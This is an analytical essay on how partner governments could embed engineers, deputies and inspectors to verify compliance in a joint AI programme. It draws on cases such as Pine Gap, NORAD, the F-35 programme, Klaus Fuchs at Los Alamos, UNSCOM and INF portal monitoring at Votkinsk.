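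The posts that offer visibility may also be shifting towards system administration. *Pine Gap War-Fighting Base's Expanding Use of AI* (Doyle, 2026) describes a data centre that opened at the base in 2024 and a new five-hectare compound whose construction began between October 2025 and April 2026. Doyle found contractors advertising in Alice Springs for a data centre systems engineer and for a technician who would also administer systems, with both jobs open only to US citizens with high security clearances. System administrators can typically see which programs run, what data they use and who has access. If Americans fill all such posts, Australians could lose sight of how software sorts the signals before an analyst looks at them, even if they keep all their posts in the Operations Room.

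A few job advertisements are weak evidence for such a large change. Australia may fill similar posts through its own agencies, and those posts would not appear in an American contractor's listings. Doyle infers from the advertisements that the expansion is at least partly for AI. Tanter told the Australian Financial Review that it was too early to know the purpose from public information, though he considered more data centre capacity inevitable. The case is still relevant to partners in an AI programme because a list of guaranteed posts can go out of date as the work changes.

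### What Australia knows and what it approves

"Full knowledge and concurrence" is the Australian government's name for the terms on which it lets foreign governments carry out military and intelligence activities on its territory. Pyne defined full knowledge as a full and detailed understanding of any capability or activity that is on Australian territory or uses Australian assets. Concurrence means that Australia approves the presence of a capability or function in support of goals both governments have agreed on. It does not mean that Australia approves each activity or task.

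Suppose the two governments agree to use a satellite to track missile tests, so that Australia has concurred in that purpose. If an American command later asks for signals from a particular test range, no Australian minister has to be consulted, although an Australian on the operations floor may well handle the request. If the Americans want to use the same satellite to find targets for air strikes, this is arguably a new purpose, and they should consult Australia first. Whether they need to consult Australia therefore depends largely on how broadly the two governments worded the original purpose, and that wording is secret.

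Pyne listed what the policy means in practice. The United States consults Australia about any new purpose or significant change to an existing one, and briefs it on the outcomes achieved. It also gives notice of new equipment and major upgrades, including communications links, early enough for Australia to check that they fit the agreed purposes. Australia can withdraw its agreement if the government thinks this necessary. In *Securing Australia’s Sovereignty*, Marles (2023) repeated most of this and named data sharing and joint operations among the mechanisms that make it work.

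Officials have sometimes described the policy more strongly. The Australian Department of Defence later released a set of briefing notes for ministers and officials, including *Australia's Unmanned Aerial Systems Policy* (2014). In notes from 2016 and 2017, officials wrote of a right to "approve or deny" foreign activities. This fits Pyne's definition if "activities" means broad functions, but a listener could easily take it to mean a check on every task. According to the same notes, Australia receives regular briefs and reviews, and in a January 2017 version officials added that these come from the US government. Some of Australia's full knowledge therefore depends on what the Americans choose to tell it. Line posts are especially useful here because someone working on the floor can compare a briefing with what happened there.

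Writing in Declassified Australia, Peter Cronau takes the phrase "Full Knowledge and Compliance", from an NSA document leaked by Edward Snowden, as a sign that the NSA expects Australia to obey. The word "compliance" in one document is weak evidence for this, and the sentence containing it suggests the opposite, because it rules out operating Pine Gap for any purpose without Australia's knowledge and compliance.

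In 1963 Whitlam, then deputy leader of the opposition Labor Party, demanded "no annihilation without representation". His party wanted joint control over individual American orders that passed through another base, at North West Cape, so that Australia could block an order to fire nuclear weapons. Rod Lyon, a strategic analyst, argues in The Strategist's *The US–Australian joint facilities and the invention of General Knowledge* (2013) that Hawke softened this demand for control into concurrence with a base's broad function. Lyon also thinks that earlier governments already had full knowledge, and cites John Gorton's 1969 assurance to parliament that his government received full information about any proposed base.

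Lyon's view is compatible with what happened to Whitlam in 1973. A prime minister can have a complete description of what a base does, from documents and briefings, and still not hear that it has gone on alert. Such a description may be enough for approving the base's purpose, but a government needs its own staff working at the base to know whether the other side is keeping to that purpose from week to week.

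What embedded staff see on the operations floor also does a government little good unless people at home, including the cabinet, pay attention to it. Lyon describes full information as confined to a small circle with a strict need to know. After the Australian Parliament (1999) held hearings on extending the Pine Gap agreement, its treaties committee had to ask for on-site access and any other information it needed to judge whether the extension was in the national interest, which shows how small the circle was. Even the ministers inside it may not have paid much attention. In *Hiding from the Light*, Tanter studied cabinet papers from 1997 about the relay station that passes on missile warnings, and found little evidence that senior ministers and their advisers had considered the issues seriously.

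### Who decides what the satellites do

Australians take part in tasking the satellites. They can request intelligence, help plan the collection and receive the results. But in the same paper in which they call Australian access complete, Ball and colleagues state that the vast majority of the tasking comes from the United States and reflects its priorities. The Chief of Facility has always been an American. Most of the 16 chiefs up to 2015 were senior CIA officers, and the more recent ones came from either the CIA or the NSA.

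Declassified Australia calls the base partly jointly operated but American-controlled. Cronau concedes that Australians are more than observers there, but objects that Australia has no independent control over the satellites, the collection software, the communications networks or the final distribution of American intelligence. By contrast, Cameron Ashe, a former Australian deputy chief, has said that he and the American chief were jointly responsible for all aspects of the facility's operations. Marles also speaks of "shared command and control".

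Both camps accept that Australians hold senior posts and that an American holds the top one, and Cronau takes many of his numbers from Ball, Robinson and Tanter. They disagree mainly about whether this arrangement deserves the word "joint". A monitor does not need to share control, just as a nuclear inspector does not run the reactor, but it does need a way to act on what it learns. The critics have a stronger case on this point than on access.

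Australia's formal remedy is to withdraw its concurrence, which is a very large threat to make over a small breach. Australia would lose a source of intelligence and missile warning that, by Marles's account, it could not replace alone, and it would offend the ally on whose nuclear protection it relies. The Americans may therefore doubt that Australia would ever withdraw it. Australians on the floor can presumably raise small problems with their colleagues, and perhaps this settles most of them. The public cannot know, because both governments keep such arguments secret.

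### Knowledge and blame

In March 2026, after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Australian Foreign Minister Penny Wong said that Australia had not taken part in the strikes (The Spokesman-Review, *Australia rules out military role in Iran conflict*). Cronau (2026), in *Australia’s Deepening Involvement in US War on Iran*, replied that a country which supplies satellite intelligence and embedded officers is part of a war even if it drops no bombs. By October, defence experts were saying that the Americans were probably using intelligence from Pine Gap for their strikes. Members of parliament demanded answers, but the government refused to say how the intelligence was used (The New Daily, *The spy base we’re not supposed to know about is getting bigger*, 2026).

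The posts make it hard for the government, which claims full knowledge, to plead ignorance. If every relevant team still has an Australian member, some Australians know whether the station collected signals over Iran. They may not know what an American commander later did with a particular intercept, because Americans control distribution. The government has chosen to say nothing, which also prevents outsiders from judging how well the posts worked.

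Under the general rule of international law, a state that helps another to commit a wrongful act shares responsibility if it knows the circumstances. Ball and colleagues write that participation brings "a measure of responsibility" for the consequences of Pine Gap's operations. Declassified Australia goes further and equates full knowledge with full culpability. This assumes that the operations are unlawful and that Australians know enough about each one, and both would need proof. In 2016, when Senator Lee Rhiannon asked whether hosting the base could make Australia complicit in American drone killings, the attorney-general answered that the cooperation was consistent with international law and declined to discuss any legal advice.

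A sending party might respond to this risk by avoiding the information. It could leave an awkward post empty or hint to its people that certain reports are unwelcome. Partners in an AI programme with military uses would face the same temptation. An engineer who signs off on a model for choosing targets gives the sending party an excellent view of how the host intends to use it, but also ties that party to the approval.

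### A Canadian deputy at NORAD

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) is a joint US-Canadian headquarters that watches for air and missile attacks. Its commander answers to both governments. By agreement, the commander and deputy cannot come from the same country, and in practice the commander has always been American and the deputy Canadian. The deputy takes charge when the commander is away, so the staff have to keep the deputy ready to take over. Canada has had this post from the beginning, whereas Australia took two decades to work up to a deputy chief.

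The Cuban missile crisis was an early test of how much Canada could learn from its officers at NORAD. The United States raised its alert level and wanted Canada to do the same with the forces it had assigned to NORAD. Prime Minister John Diefenbaker hesitated, partly because President Kennedy had told him of the American plans so late. His defence minister, Douglas Harkness, quietly got the forces ready before the cabinet had agreed. Canadian officers at NORAD learned of the alert through their own headquarters, but Kennedy and his advisers had made the decisions behind it in the White House, where Canadians held no posts.

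A later dispute concerned missile defence. The two governments agreed that NORAD could pass its missile warnings to the American commands responsible for shooting missiles down, but Canada then declined to join the defence system. Under that arrangement, Canadians help to detect an incoming missile, but only Americans decide whether to intercept it. Lieutenant-General Pierre St-Amand, then deputy commander, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that American policy, as he understood it in Colorado, was not to defend Canada against such an attack. Although he had no say in the policy, he had learned it through his post and could describe it in public to his own country's legislators, which no one at Pine Gap could do.

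### The red card

When several countries fight an air campaign together, each may post an officer, known as the red card holder, to the shared operations centre with the power to refuse missions on its behalf. The veto usually covers only the holder's own national aircraft, so the coalition can give a refused target to another country. The veto still gives the holder information about missions in advance, because a refusal is useful only before take-off. Planners therefore have to show the holder the target, and usually the expected harm to civilians, in time to refuse.

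In NATO's air war over Kosovo, allied governments reviewed sensitive targets and sometimes refused them. France objected to bombing certain targets in Belgrade, and President Jacques Chirac later claimed credit for the bridges still standing there. American commanders complained about the delays. They also planned some missions separately, using stealth bombers and other weapons that only the United States would operate, and kept the details out of the allied channel. Secrecy about the aircraft was one reason, but the separate planning also left allies with less to review. A host that finds a veto irritating has a motive to move work out of the veto holder's sight, and a deputy without a veto creates that motive less often.

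The Dutch experience in Iraq shows another weakness, which is dependence on a partner's information. During the campaign against Islamic State, Dutch F-16s bombed a car bomb factory in the town of Hawija. The explosives inside caused a much larger blast than planners had expected, which destroyed the surrounding neighbourhood and killed dozens of civilians. A Dutch officer known as a red card holder could have refused the target but let the mission go ahead. A Dutch commission of inquiry later criticised the country's heavy reliance on American information. The officer had a real veto over the strike, but depended on the Americans for much of the information needed to use it well. Australians at Pine Gap have almost the reverse problem.

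### What makes a post worth having

A post provides visibility only if decisions have to pass through it, and its title is a poor guide to whether they do. A partner negotiating for a deputy director's job should ask what would stop if the deputy went home for a month. If large training runs could start as usual, the job is closer to an observer's. Once in the post, the deputy can also compare the cluster's logs with the requests for approval. If the logs show 400 large jobs in a month and only 340 came to the deputy for approval, the other 60 took another route, and the deputy can ask why.

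Some decisions will happen above any post that a partner can get, as Kennedy's did. A partner should therefore seek posts junior enough to be involved in the work and senior enough that others must explain it to whoever holds them. In an AI programme, likely candidates are the person who allocates computing time, the manager on duty during a training run, and whoever signs the release of a model after its safety tests. The partners should also agree to review the list of posts whenever they change equipment or move work to new systems. At Pine Gap, Australia is supposed to hear about major upgrades in advance, and could then ask who will administer them.

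The holder also needs enough expertise to question what colleagues present. A partner with little experience of training large models may have few such people, and a host can exploit this by offering an impressive post to someone who will not understand the paperwork. Australia built up its presence at Pine Gap over decades, but most AI programmes are unlikely to last that long. A weaker partner could start by sending engineers to work under the host's managers, then move the best of them into line posts after a year or two. It could also keep a few specialists at home for the holder to consult, as the Dutch officer might have consulted an independent expert on explosives.

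That kind of consultation is possible only if the person in the post may report to their own government. St-Amand could explain American policy to a parliamentary committee, but an Australian who works for a contractor at Pine Gap may not be free to tell even an Australian official what they saw at work. Someone in an AI post could likewise know which run broke the agreement but be barred by the terms of the job from reporting it.

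## Whom the embedded person serves

Before a foreign engineer starts work, the two governments normally agree in writing who will give the engineer orders, who will pay them, and what they may tell people at home. These terms make up the engineer's legal status, which determines whether they can act as a monitor.

### What American rules let foreign staff pass on

The US armed forces have set out such terms in unusual detail. Their basic text is the Department of Defense's *Visits and Assignments of Foreign Nationals* (Directive 5230.20, 2005), which the Department of War's official list of directives, *DoW Issuances*, still listed as current in August 2026. The directive requires a legally binding international agreement for nearly every assignment. The host also appoints a contact officer, who controls the foreign guest's meetings, requests and access. The U.S. Army's *Foreign Disclosure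 and Contacts with Foreign Representatives* (2015) adds detailed rules for Army sites.

Besides liaison officers, the rules cover two other groups. Exchange personnel fill a post in an American organisation and do its work. Cooperative programme personnel join the office that manages a joint project. Both are therefore secondees, and neither may also serve as a liaison officer. The table gives the Army's version, with engineers and scientists as the example of exchange personnel.

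| | Liaison officer | Exchange engineer or scientist | Cooperative programme staff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Work | Presents the sending government's views | A job in an Army organisation | A job in the joint project's office |
| Takes direction from | The sending government | An American supervisor | An American programme manager |
| May carry classified papers home | Yes, if both governments authorise it | No | No |
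| May work at a contractor's site | Yes, if the company agrees | No | No |

The most important rule for monitoring is that exchange engineers and cooperative staff may not act as "conduits" to their own governments. They may not pass on classified or controlled information, or requests for it, and neither government may use them to exchange technical data.

The Army also forbids putting these people in any post where they could see information that it has not approved for release to their government. A foreign engineer should therefore see only what the government at home could have received anyway. The ban protects the Army's control over how the information gets there. On the official route, a disclosure officer decides on each release and records it. But that route starts with a request to the host, so a partner who suspected a hidden training run would have to ask the host for the schedule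 that reveals it.

The wording leaves a little room for disclosure. An impression that the project is running late, or that colleagues have stopped coming to meetings, is hardly technical data. But "controlled unclassified information" is a broad category, and cooperative staff "serve at the pleasure" of the Army, so most of them would probably rather say too little than risk sharing something they shouldn't.

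Other rules limit what they can see. The U.S. Army bars foreign secondees from serving as duty officer, the military equivalent of the duty manager's post that would give a monitor such a good view of a cluster. Cooperative staff may consult controlled information only at their workplace and during normal duty hours, which rules out the night shift. They may use a computer unsupervised only if they need all the information they can reach on it and the Army has approved all of it for their government.

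A disclosure letter states what each foreign colleague may learn, but only Americans may see it, and the supervisor must not show it to the person it describes. A foreign engineer whose question goes unanswered therefore cannot tell whether a colleague is following the letter or hiding a breach. Asking around is also risky, because the Army treats "undue interest" in its people or their duties as official misconduct, which contact officers must report to counterintelligence. An engineer who noticed that 30 colleagues had stopped attending planning meetings, and asked where they had gone, could be reported.

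The Army's ban on contractor sites would matter a great deal in an AI programme, because companies do most of the frontier work. It is stricter than the directive, which allows cooperative staff at a contractor's site if the company and the security authorities agree in advance who will oversee them. By contrast, the U.S. Code (2020) lets the Pentagon send its own research staff abroad to work in private companies that support a foreign defence ministry, if the Secretary of State agrees. The United States could therefore put an engineer inside an ally's AI company through an exchange that the Army would not offer in return.

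Monitoring by secondees is still possible, since the Army can grant waivers and the two governments can write their own terms. But if the partners copy a standard exchange agreement, which is the quickest way to get people in place, their secondees will not be allowed to report to them unless the partners negotiate that right separately.

### Turkey loses its desks in the F-35 office

The host can also end an embedded person's placement. The United States developed the F-35 fighter with eight partner countries, including Turkey, and the partners sent staff to work in the programme's Joint Program Office near Washington. In 2019 Turkey was about to receive the S-400, a Russian air defence system, and American officials feared that Russia could use the system to learn how to detect the F-35.

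*US Outlines Plan to Remove Turkey from F-35 Program* (2019) describes a timetable that Patrick Shanahan, the acting US defence secretary, sent Turkey in early June. All Turkish staff would leave the programme office by 31 July, and the Pentagon would then cancel their travel orders and access cards and bar them from the premises. Turkey would also miss the programme's annual meeting of chief executives on 12 June, so it began to lose information within days. According to the Department of Defense, Ellen Lord, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, told reporters that all of the steps could be reversed.

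Turkey took delivery of the S-400 in July. On 17 July Lord announced that roughly 20 Turks at the programme office would lose their access, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration kicks Turkish pilots out after removing Turkey from the F-35 program*. Marine Corps Times' *Turkey officially kicked out of F-35 program* (2019) reported that she now spoke of unwinding the relationship and would not say whether Turkey could return if it gave up the S-400. In its *Press Release Regarding the U.S.’s removing of Turkey from F35 Program* (2019), the Turkish foreign ministry called the decision unilateral and unfair to a main partner, and complained that Washington had never answered Turkey's proposal for a working group that would include NATO.

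The Pentagon's stated reason was a purchase by the Turkish government, which the 20 people at the programme office could not control. A partner that relies on embedded staff can lose them in a quarrel about anything, which is when it most needs to know what the other side is doing. In terms of the inspection game, the probability of inspection drops to zero just when the host may have the most to gain from a breach.

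Lord's two statements also suggest that access was a bargaining chip. In June the threat of removal was meant to change Turkey's mind about the S-400. A government whose monitors work in the host's building gives the host similar leverage, and may hesitate to report a breach for fear that the host will remove them. Turkey at least had nearly eight weeks' notice between the letter and the deadline, long enough for a government to debrief its people and list the questions they could still answer.

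### British pilots over Syria

A host that commands another country's people can also create trouble for the country that sent them. In 2013 the British parliament voted against military action in Syria, and in 2014 it approved air strikes on Islamic State in Iraq only. In July 2015 a freedom of information request revealed that British pilots had been bombing Syria as members of allied air forces, according to the BBC's *Syria air strikes conducted by UK military pilots*.

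The government answered that Britain itself was not conducting strikes there. In the Ministry of Defence's *Defence in the media 17 July 2015*, a spokesperson said that embedded personnel act under the host's command and are "effectively operating as foreign troops". The BBC's *Fallon denies MPs 'kept in dark' about UK role in Syrian air strikes* reported that Michael Fallon, the defence secretary, told parliament this was standard practice and "not a British military operation".

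The numbers were small. In a written statement (Parallel Parliament, *Monday 20th July 2015*, 2015), the government said that more than 250 British exchange personnel were serving with allies, and that up to 80 people had been embedded with American, Canadian and French forces for operations against Islamic State. In a speech the same day (Parallel Parliament, *Counter-ISIL Coalition Strategy*, 2015), Fallon said that five pilots were with forces striking Syria. He did not say that all five had dropped bombs, though the BBC understood him that way.

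Fallon's argument is correct about command, because an American officer chose the targets and the American government answered for the campaign. The argument is weaker on responsibility. The same written statement says that ministers have to approve every British embed who deploys on an ally's operations, so they had agreed to put these pilots where they might bomb Syria. The prime minister, David Cameron, knew that the bombing had happened. A British pilot in an American squadron also remains subject to British law. Members of parliament had good reason to feel that the government had done through an exchange scheme what they had refused to let it do openly, even if nobody planned it that way.

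In an AI programme, a government might lend engineers to an ally's laboratory for general research and find a year later that they had improved a targeting model for a war its parliament had voted to stay out of. The usual protection is a caveat, a written condition that names tasks the secondee will not do. A caveat against weapons work would prevent this, but it would also keep the government's engineers off the team where they would be most likely to see a breach of the limits on military use.

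The affair also complicates the idea of reporting to "the sending party", because ministers were informed about Syria but parliament was not. A monitor's report can reach the right government but go no further than officials who would prefer that nobody else see it.

### What secondees say about their loyalties

The European Commission borrows many officials from EU member states, usually for a few years. These seconded national experts remain employees of their home governments, which normally continue to pay their salaries, but they must serve only the Commission's interests and may not take instructions from home. Their formal position is close to that of a secondee in a joint AI laboratory.

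Jarle Trondal, Caspar van den Berg and Semin Suvarierol surveyed and interviewed current and former experts about their loyalties. The experts reported loyalty mainly to their own department in the Commission, to their professional expertise, and to Europe as a whole, and much less to their home government. But most of the Commission's influence on them faded after they went home.

A government that sent experts to Brussels to monitor work there would therefore learn little from them during the posting. It might learn more by debriefing them after they return, when they work for the ministry again, still remember a good deal, and no longer have to face their Commission colleagues. But a debriefing after two years is late for monitoring a training run, which lasts months.

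These answers are evidence of how secondees see themselves, and only indirectly of what they do. Secondees formally required to ignore instructions from home have an obvious reason to tell a researcher that they do. The Commission is also a friendly host. Its experts rarely handle secrets that their governments would punish them for withholding, so the survey is weak evidence of how an engineer would behave with evidence of a breach.

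A survey also describes the typical secondee, so it can miss the rare leaker a host worries about. If 300 secondees picked at random all truthfully denied passing secrets to anyone, 1 per cent of all secondees could still be leakers, because a sample of that size would include no leakers about one time in 20 (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

### Fuchs and the British at Los Alamos

At Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, one exceptional person among about two dozen was enough. The British scientists went there under an agreement that Roosevelt and Churchill signed at Quebec in August 1943. James Chadwick, who discovered the neutron, led the British mission. His scientists joined American groups wherever the laboratory needed them, rather than working as a separate team, and some led groups.

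Otto Frisch ran the group that tested how close a mass of uranium was to a chain reaction. Rudolf Peierls led theoretical work on implosion, the method of squeezing a ball of plutonium with explosives until it detonates. James Tuck worked on the shaped explosives for implosion, and William Penney calculated the damage a bomb would do. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, wanted to keep each group ignorant of the others' work. But Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, thought people solve problems faster when they know what the problems are, and he held regular talks open to the scientific staff.

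Each British scientist therefore knew one part of the bomb very well and much of the rest in outline. Together they knew more about the design than any inspector could have learned, although the Americans kept them out of the plutonium plant at Hanford. After Congress cut off nuclear cooperation in 1946, Britain used what the scientists had learned to build its own bomb, with Penney in charge, and tested it in 1952.

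Klaus Fuchs, a theorist in Peierls's group, was a German communist who had fled the Nazis and become a British citizen. He had already been passing secrets to the Soviet Union while in Britain. His work on implosion at Los Alamos required him to understand the plutonium bomb in detail. In June 1945, weeks before the first test, he gave a description of it to a Soviet courier in Santa Fe. The Soviet Union's first bomb, tested in August 1949, was a close copy. Decoded Soviet telegrams led investigators to Fuchs, who confessed in January 1950, and a British court sentenced him to 14 years in prison.

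Through the access his job gave him, Fuchs saw what a good monitor in his post would have seen, and he reported it to a government outside the agreement. A host is unlikely to be able to tell a monitor from a spy by watching what each one reads, because both have a reason to read everything the job allows.

The Americans had relied on Britain to vet its own people. British security officers knew of Fuchs's communist past but judged the risk acceptable, and Groves accepted their assurance. Host governments still largely work this way. Under the American directive, the foreign government sends a "security assurance", a written confirmation that its visitor holds the right clearance and needs to know the information. The host could also ask to do its own vetting, but the sending party would then have to hand over files on the person's debts, relatives and past, which an intelligence service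 could use to recruit them.

Excluding the British would not have stopped the leaks, because two Americans at Los Alamos, the young physicist Theodore Hall and the machinist David Greenglass, also passed information to the Soviet Union. It would also have deprived the laboratory of some of its best theorists. The Fuchs case strongly supports careful vetting, but it is a fairly weak argument against admitting foreigners.

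The argument is stronger for AI because someone who copies a model's weights can run the model as soon as they have enough chips, whereas Soviet physicists needed four years and an enormous industry to turn Fuchs's description into a bomb. AI companies already worry about losing trade secrets, and would reasonably insist that a foreign engineer never be able to copy weights, even if the engineer has nearly every other kind of access.

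### Inspectors on loan in Iraq

Fuchs deceived the government that sent him, whereas in Iraq the trouble came from governments using lent staff for their own purposes. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council set up a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. UNSCOM had few staff of its own. Governments lent it most of its inspectors and kept paying them, which gave it weapons specialists quickly and cheaply. Most of these specialists came from the few countries that had them, above all the United States and Britain, and some came from intelligence agencies.

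This worked well at first. By 1995 UNSCOM's biologists had noticed that Iraq had imported far more growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories grow bacteria, than its hospitals could use. That July, Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents in an offensive programme, though it denied until August that it had put them into weapons. To get the first admission, the inspectors needed import data, which governments gave them, and enough microbiology to see that the quantities were far too large for medical use.

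But Iraq went on hiding documents and equipment, so UNSCOM's inspectors began listening to Iraqi radio traffic to learn who was moving the material and where. They could not process all the intercepts themselves, so they depended on national intelligence services, and the Americans came to control much of the effort. In early 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used UNSCOM as cover to eavesdrop on the Iraqi leadership for its own purposes. Richard Butler, then head of UNSCOM, denied knowingly letting any government do so.

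The two purposes were hard to separate. The security organisation that Iraq used to hide weapons files also protected Saddam Hussein, so a conversation between its officers might reveal both where a truck of documents was going and where Saddam would sleep. An inspector could have a proper reason to intercept it, and an American analyst could use the same transcript to pick targets. In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq, and their targets included the security forces around Saddam. Iraq had called the inspectors spies for years, often as an excuse for obstructing them. The accusation was now credible, and Iraq never let UNSCOM back.

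In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC, led by Hans Blix, a former head of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Its inspectors were UN employees, paid from Iraqi oil revenue that the UN controlled, and could not take instructions from any government. Blix recruited from many more countries and ran special training courses for the newcomers. He still accepted tips from intelligence agencies about where to look, but insisted that governments get no private reports on what he found there.

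Inspectors hired on UN contracts had less experience. People who know how to make anthrax or nerve gas in quantity mostly work for a handful of governments, and few would leave a secure post for a short UN contract. Former UNSCOM inspectors complained that their successors knew too little about weapons and Iraqi methods of deception. The one-way rule probably had a drawback too, since an agency that never hears whether its tip was right has less reason to send a good one and cannot correct its mistakes.

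UNMOVIC's inspectors worked in Iraq from November 2002 until just before the invasion of March 2003. They visited hundreds of sites and found no active programme to make chemical or biological weapons. American search teams later found no stockpiles either. These findings are a poor test of whether the inspectors had lost expertise through the change, because in a country with no stockpiles, a team that could not recognise one would have reported the same thing.

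The dispute over Iraq's missiles is better evidence. UNMOVIC found that one type, the Al Samoud 2, had flown further than the permitted 150 kilometres. Iraq disputed the significance of this, so Blix called together missile experts from several countries, who examined the data and agreed that the design broke the limit. Iraq began destroying the missiles in March 2003. UNMOVIC had borrowed national experts for one technical question without giving them a permanent place in the inspections.

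The change probably did more good than harm. By 1999 UNSCOM had better experts than UNMOVIC would ever have, but it had no access to Iraq, so it could not detect anything there. However, UNMOVIC had nearly three years to recruit and train staff before it entered Iraq, and partners in a fast-moving AI programme could not count on having that long. Few people outside the leading AI companies know how to audit a very large training run, so a joint programme that hired only independent staff would also start short of experts. It could use Blix's method and call in specialists from companies or governments to answer particular questions, showing them only the relevant records.

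### Terms to settle in advance

Partners in an AI programme can avoid some of these troubles by writing four terms into the agreement before anyone arrives.

The party that pays an embedded person's salary can stop it, and usually controls their next promotion too. The US Army has a liaison officer's own government pay for everything, including office space, which is reasonable for someone who openly speaks for that government. UNMOVIC's arrangement is better for a monitor whose findings both sides should believe. Iraqi oil revenue paid for its inspectors, but Iraq could not withhold the money. Two partners could do something similar by each paying several years' costs into a fund at the start. Even then, an engineer on a two-year loan will soon need another job and may favour whoever could offer one. A fixed term with a guaranteed post afterwards would help.

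The sending party will want to withdraw someone who has fallen ill, made enemies or begun to act strangely. The host will want to expel a suspected spy at once, and the Fuchs case makes it hard to argue that it should wait. The agreement can allow both and still protect the sending party's right to have someone there. For example, the host could remove any named person without giving reasons, but would have to admit a replacement within ten days. If the position stayed empty for longer, neither partner could start a training run above an agreed size. A host could still expel everyone, as the Pentagon did with the Turks, but it would then have to halt its own large runs or openly break the agreement.

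The safest arrangement for a host is to let the embedded person report only a short list of facts: how many chips a run used, when it started and stopped, whether the agreed safety test took place before release, and which model the host then put into use. The agreement has to specify that these facts do not count as controlled technical information, or a rule like the Army's will override it. Because a short list cannot cover breaches that nobody has thought of, partners could add a general clause that lets the embedded person report "a reason to believe" that the host has broken a named term, without the technical details. The other side could then send a resident inspector to look.

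Secondees could help with monitoring even if they never write a report. Once a month, an official from each side could ask every foreign engineer the same ten questions, to be answered yes, no or don't know. Because everyone would answer, the host would find it harder to punish a single informant, and an engineer would not have to decide alone whether something was worth mentioning. However, the host's official would also hear the answers, so a frightened engineer might say "don't know". An anonymous written ballot would offer some protection in a group of 20 but almost none in a group of three.

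If an embedded person's reports go straight to the sending party's intelligence service, the host will treat every embedded person as a spy, with some justification. A separate compliance office could receive the reports instead and pass on only its conclusions. The host cannot verify that the office keeps the raw reports to itself, just as Iraq could not have verified what Washington did with UNSCOM's intercepts. But the host can be given a copy of each report, and if the reports contain little beyond the listed facts, an intelligence service gains little from reading them. Reports of a suspected secret run would need an exception, because a copy would alert the host, which could then hide the run.

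The compliance office also needs to report to someone who did not negotiate the deal. Ministers who have staked their reputation on a joint programme may not want to learn that the partner is cheating, and in the Syrian case ministers withheld information about their own pilots from parliament. A small committee of legislators with security clearances could receive the office's conclusions at the same time as the minister.

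## Resident inspectors between rivals

Allies can leave some of these terms vague and rely on goodwill, but the United States and the Soviet Union had little of it in July 1988, when each sent inspectors to live near one of the other's missile plants. The Soviet (later Russian) inspectors stayed for nearly 13 years and the Americans for 21.

### The gate at Votkinsk

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a whole class of American and Soviet ground-launched missiles, including the production of new ones. The production ban was hard to check at Votkinsk, a closed city about 1,000 kilometres northeast of Moscow, because the plant there had assembled the banned SS-20 and was still assembling the SS-25, a longer-range missile that remained legal. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, the two missiles had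 similar first stages and left the plant in similar canisters on similar railcars. The SS-20's second stage was 20 centimetres shorter than the SS-25's (2.87 metres against 3.07), and the Americans had to detect that difference inside a closed canister.

The negotiators settled on portal monitoring, in which inspectors watch what leaves a plant but never go inside. Each side could station up to 30 inspectors at one plant, day and night, for up to 13 years. At Votkinsk, the Americans could patrol the perimeter and stop any railcar large and heavy enough to hold a banned missile. They could weigh, measure and scan it to find the length and diameter of the missile inside. Eight times a year, they could pick a missile at random and look inside its open canister.

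Eight openings alone would have been a weak check. If the plant had shipped 80 canisters in a year and five of them held SS-20s, the inspectors would have had about a 42 per cent chance of opening at least one of those five. A scanner could check every missile that left the plant, which is why the Americans considered it critical.

The United States made no legal missile that resembled a banned one, so it had no equivalent plant for the Soviets to watch. For reciprocity, the negotiators let them monitor a factory in Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II until 1987. Soviet inspectors could stop, measure and weigh the larger vehicles as they left. They were unlikely to find much, but their presence gave the Americans a reason to be considerate hosts. According to the Federation of American Scientists, American officials were repeatedly guided by the treaty and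 by equal treatment of the two teams.

The inspectors at Votkinsk lived under tight restrictions. Phyllis Sanders, a nurse who joined the team in February 1991, described 30 people living on about 2.5 acres. They had to ask a day ahead to go out, their hosts often refused, and an escort came on every trip. Everyone, including the nurse, worked 12-hour shifts in a small metal building full of monitoring equipment. The Soviet inspectors in Utah had a $1.6 million apartment complex with a swimming pool and a tennis court, which the Americans built and the Soviets paid for. The rules at Votkinsk prevented most of the casual contact through which embedded staff overhear things. They probably also made the inspectors acceptable at a plant that was building some of the Soviet Union's most modern nuclear missiles.

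### The scanner dispute of 1990

CargoScan, the American scanner, was an X-ray machine big enough for a railcar. The Americans did not finish installing it until January 1990, so for the first 18 months they relied on visual inspection and hand measurements. In late February Soviet officials objected to the storage of its data on magnetic tape, the joint operating procedures, and its X-ray safety. Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, who commanded the American site, answered each point by citing the treaty and a memorandum the two governments had signed in December 1989 to settle such details, but the Soviets disagreed.

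On 1 March a railcar came out with a missile inside. Peterson's team measured it by hand and asked to scan it, but the Soviets refused because they had not accepted that CargoScan was ready. Both sides agreed to put the railcar in a building inside the American compound, where inspectors watched it constantly while senior officials of both governments reviewed the problem. On the evening of 9 March the Soviets announced that they were taking the railcar away immediately and that more would leave without a scan.

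Peterson declared that the Soviets had denied the United States its treaty rights. He ordered photographs and asked to see inside the canister, and the Soviets opened it. Two more missiles left that day after only a manual inspection. US Secretary of State James Baker protested to Soviet Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze, and the two governments sent experts to Votkinsk for five days. The Federation of American Scientists recounts that the experts agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns and still let CargoScan do what the memorandum required. By the end of March the Americans were scanning railcars.

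The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* describes the affair as a rare low point for the treaty. The dispute stayed fairly small partly because Peterson always had another option short of accusing the Soviets of wrecking the agreement. He could measure the railcar, hold it, photograph it, look inside, and then refer the problem to the governments, which already had a standing commission in Geneva for such disputes.

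Even so, two missiles left without a scan, and nobody could recover the missing images afterwards. The United States could tolerate this because two extra missiles would hardly have mattered when each side's arsenal numbered in the thousands. In an AI programme, however, a single unchecked copy of a model's weights might defeat the agreement.

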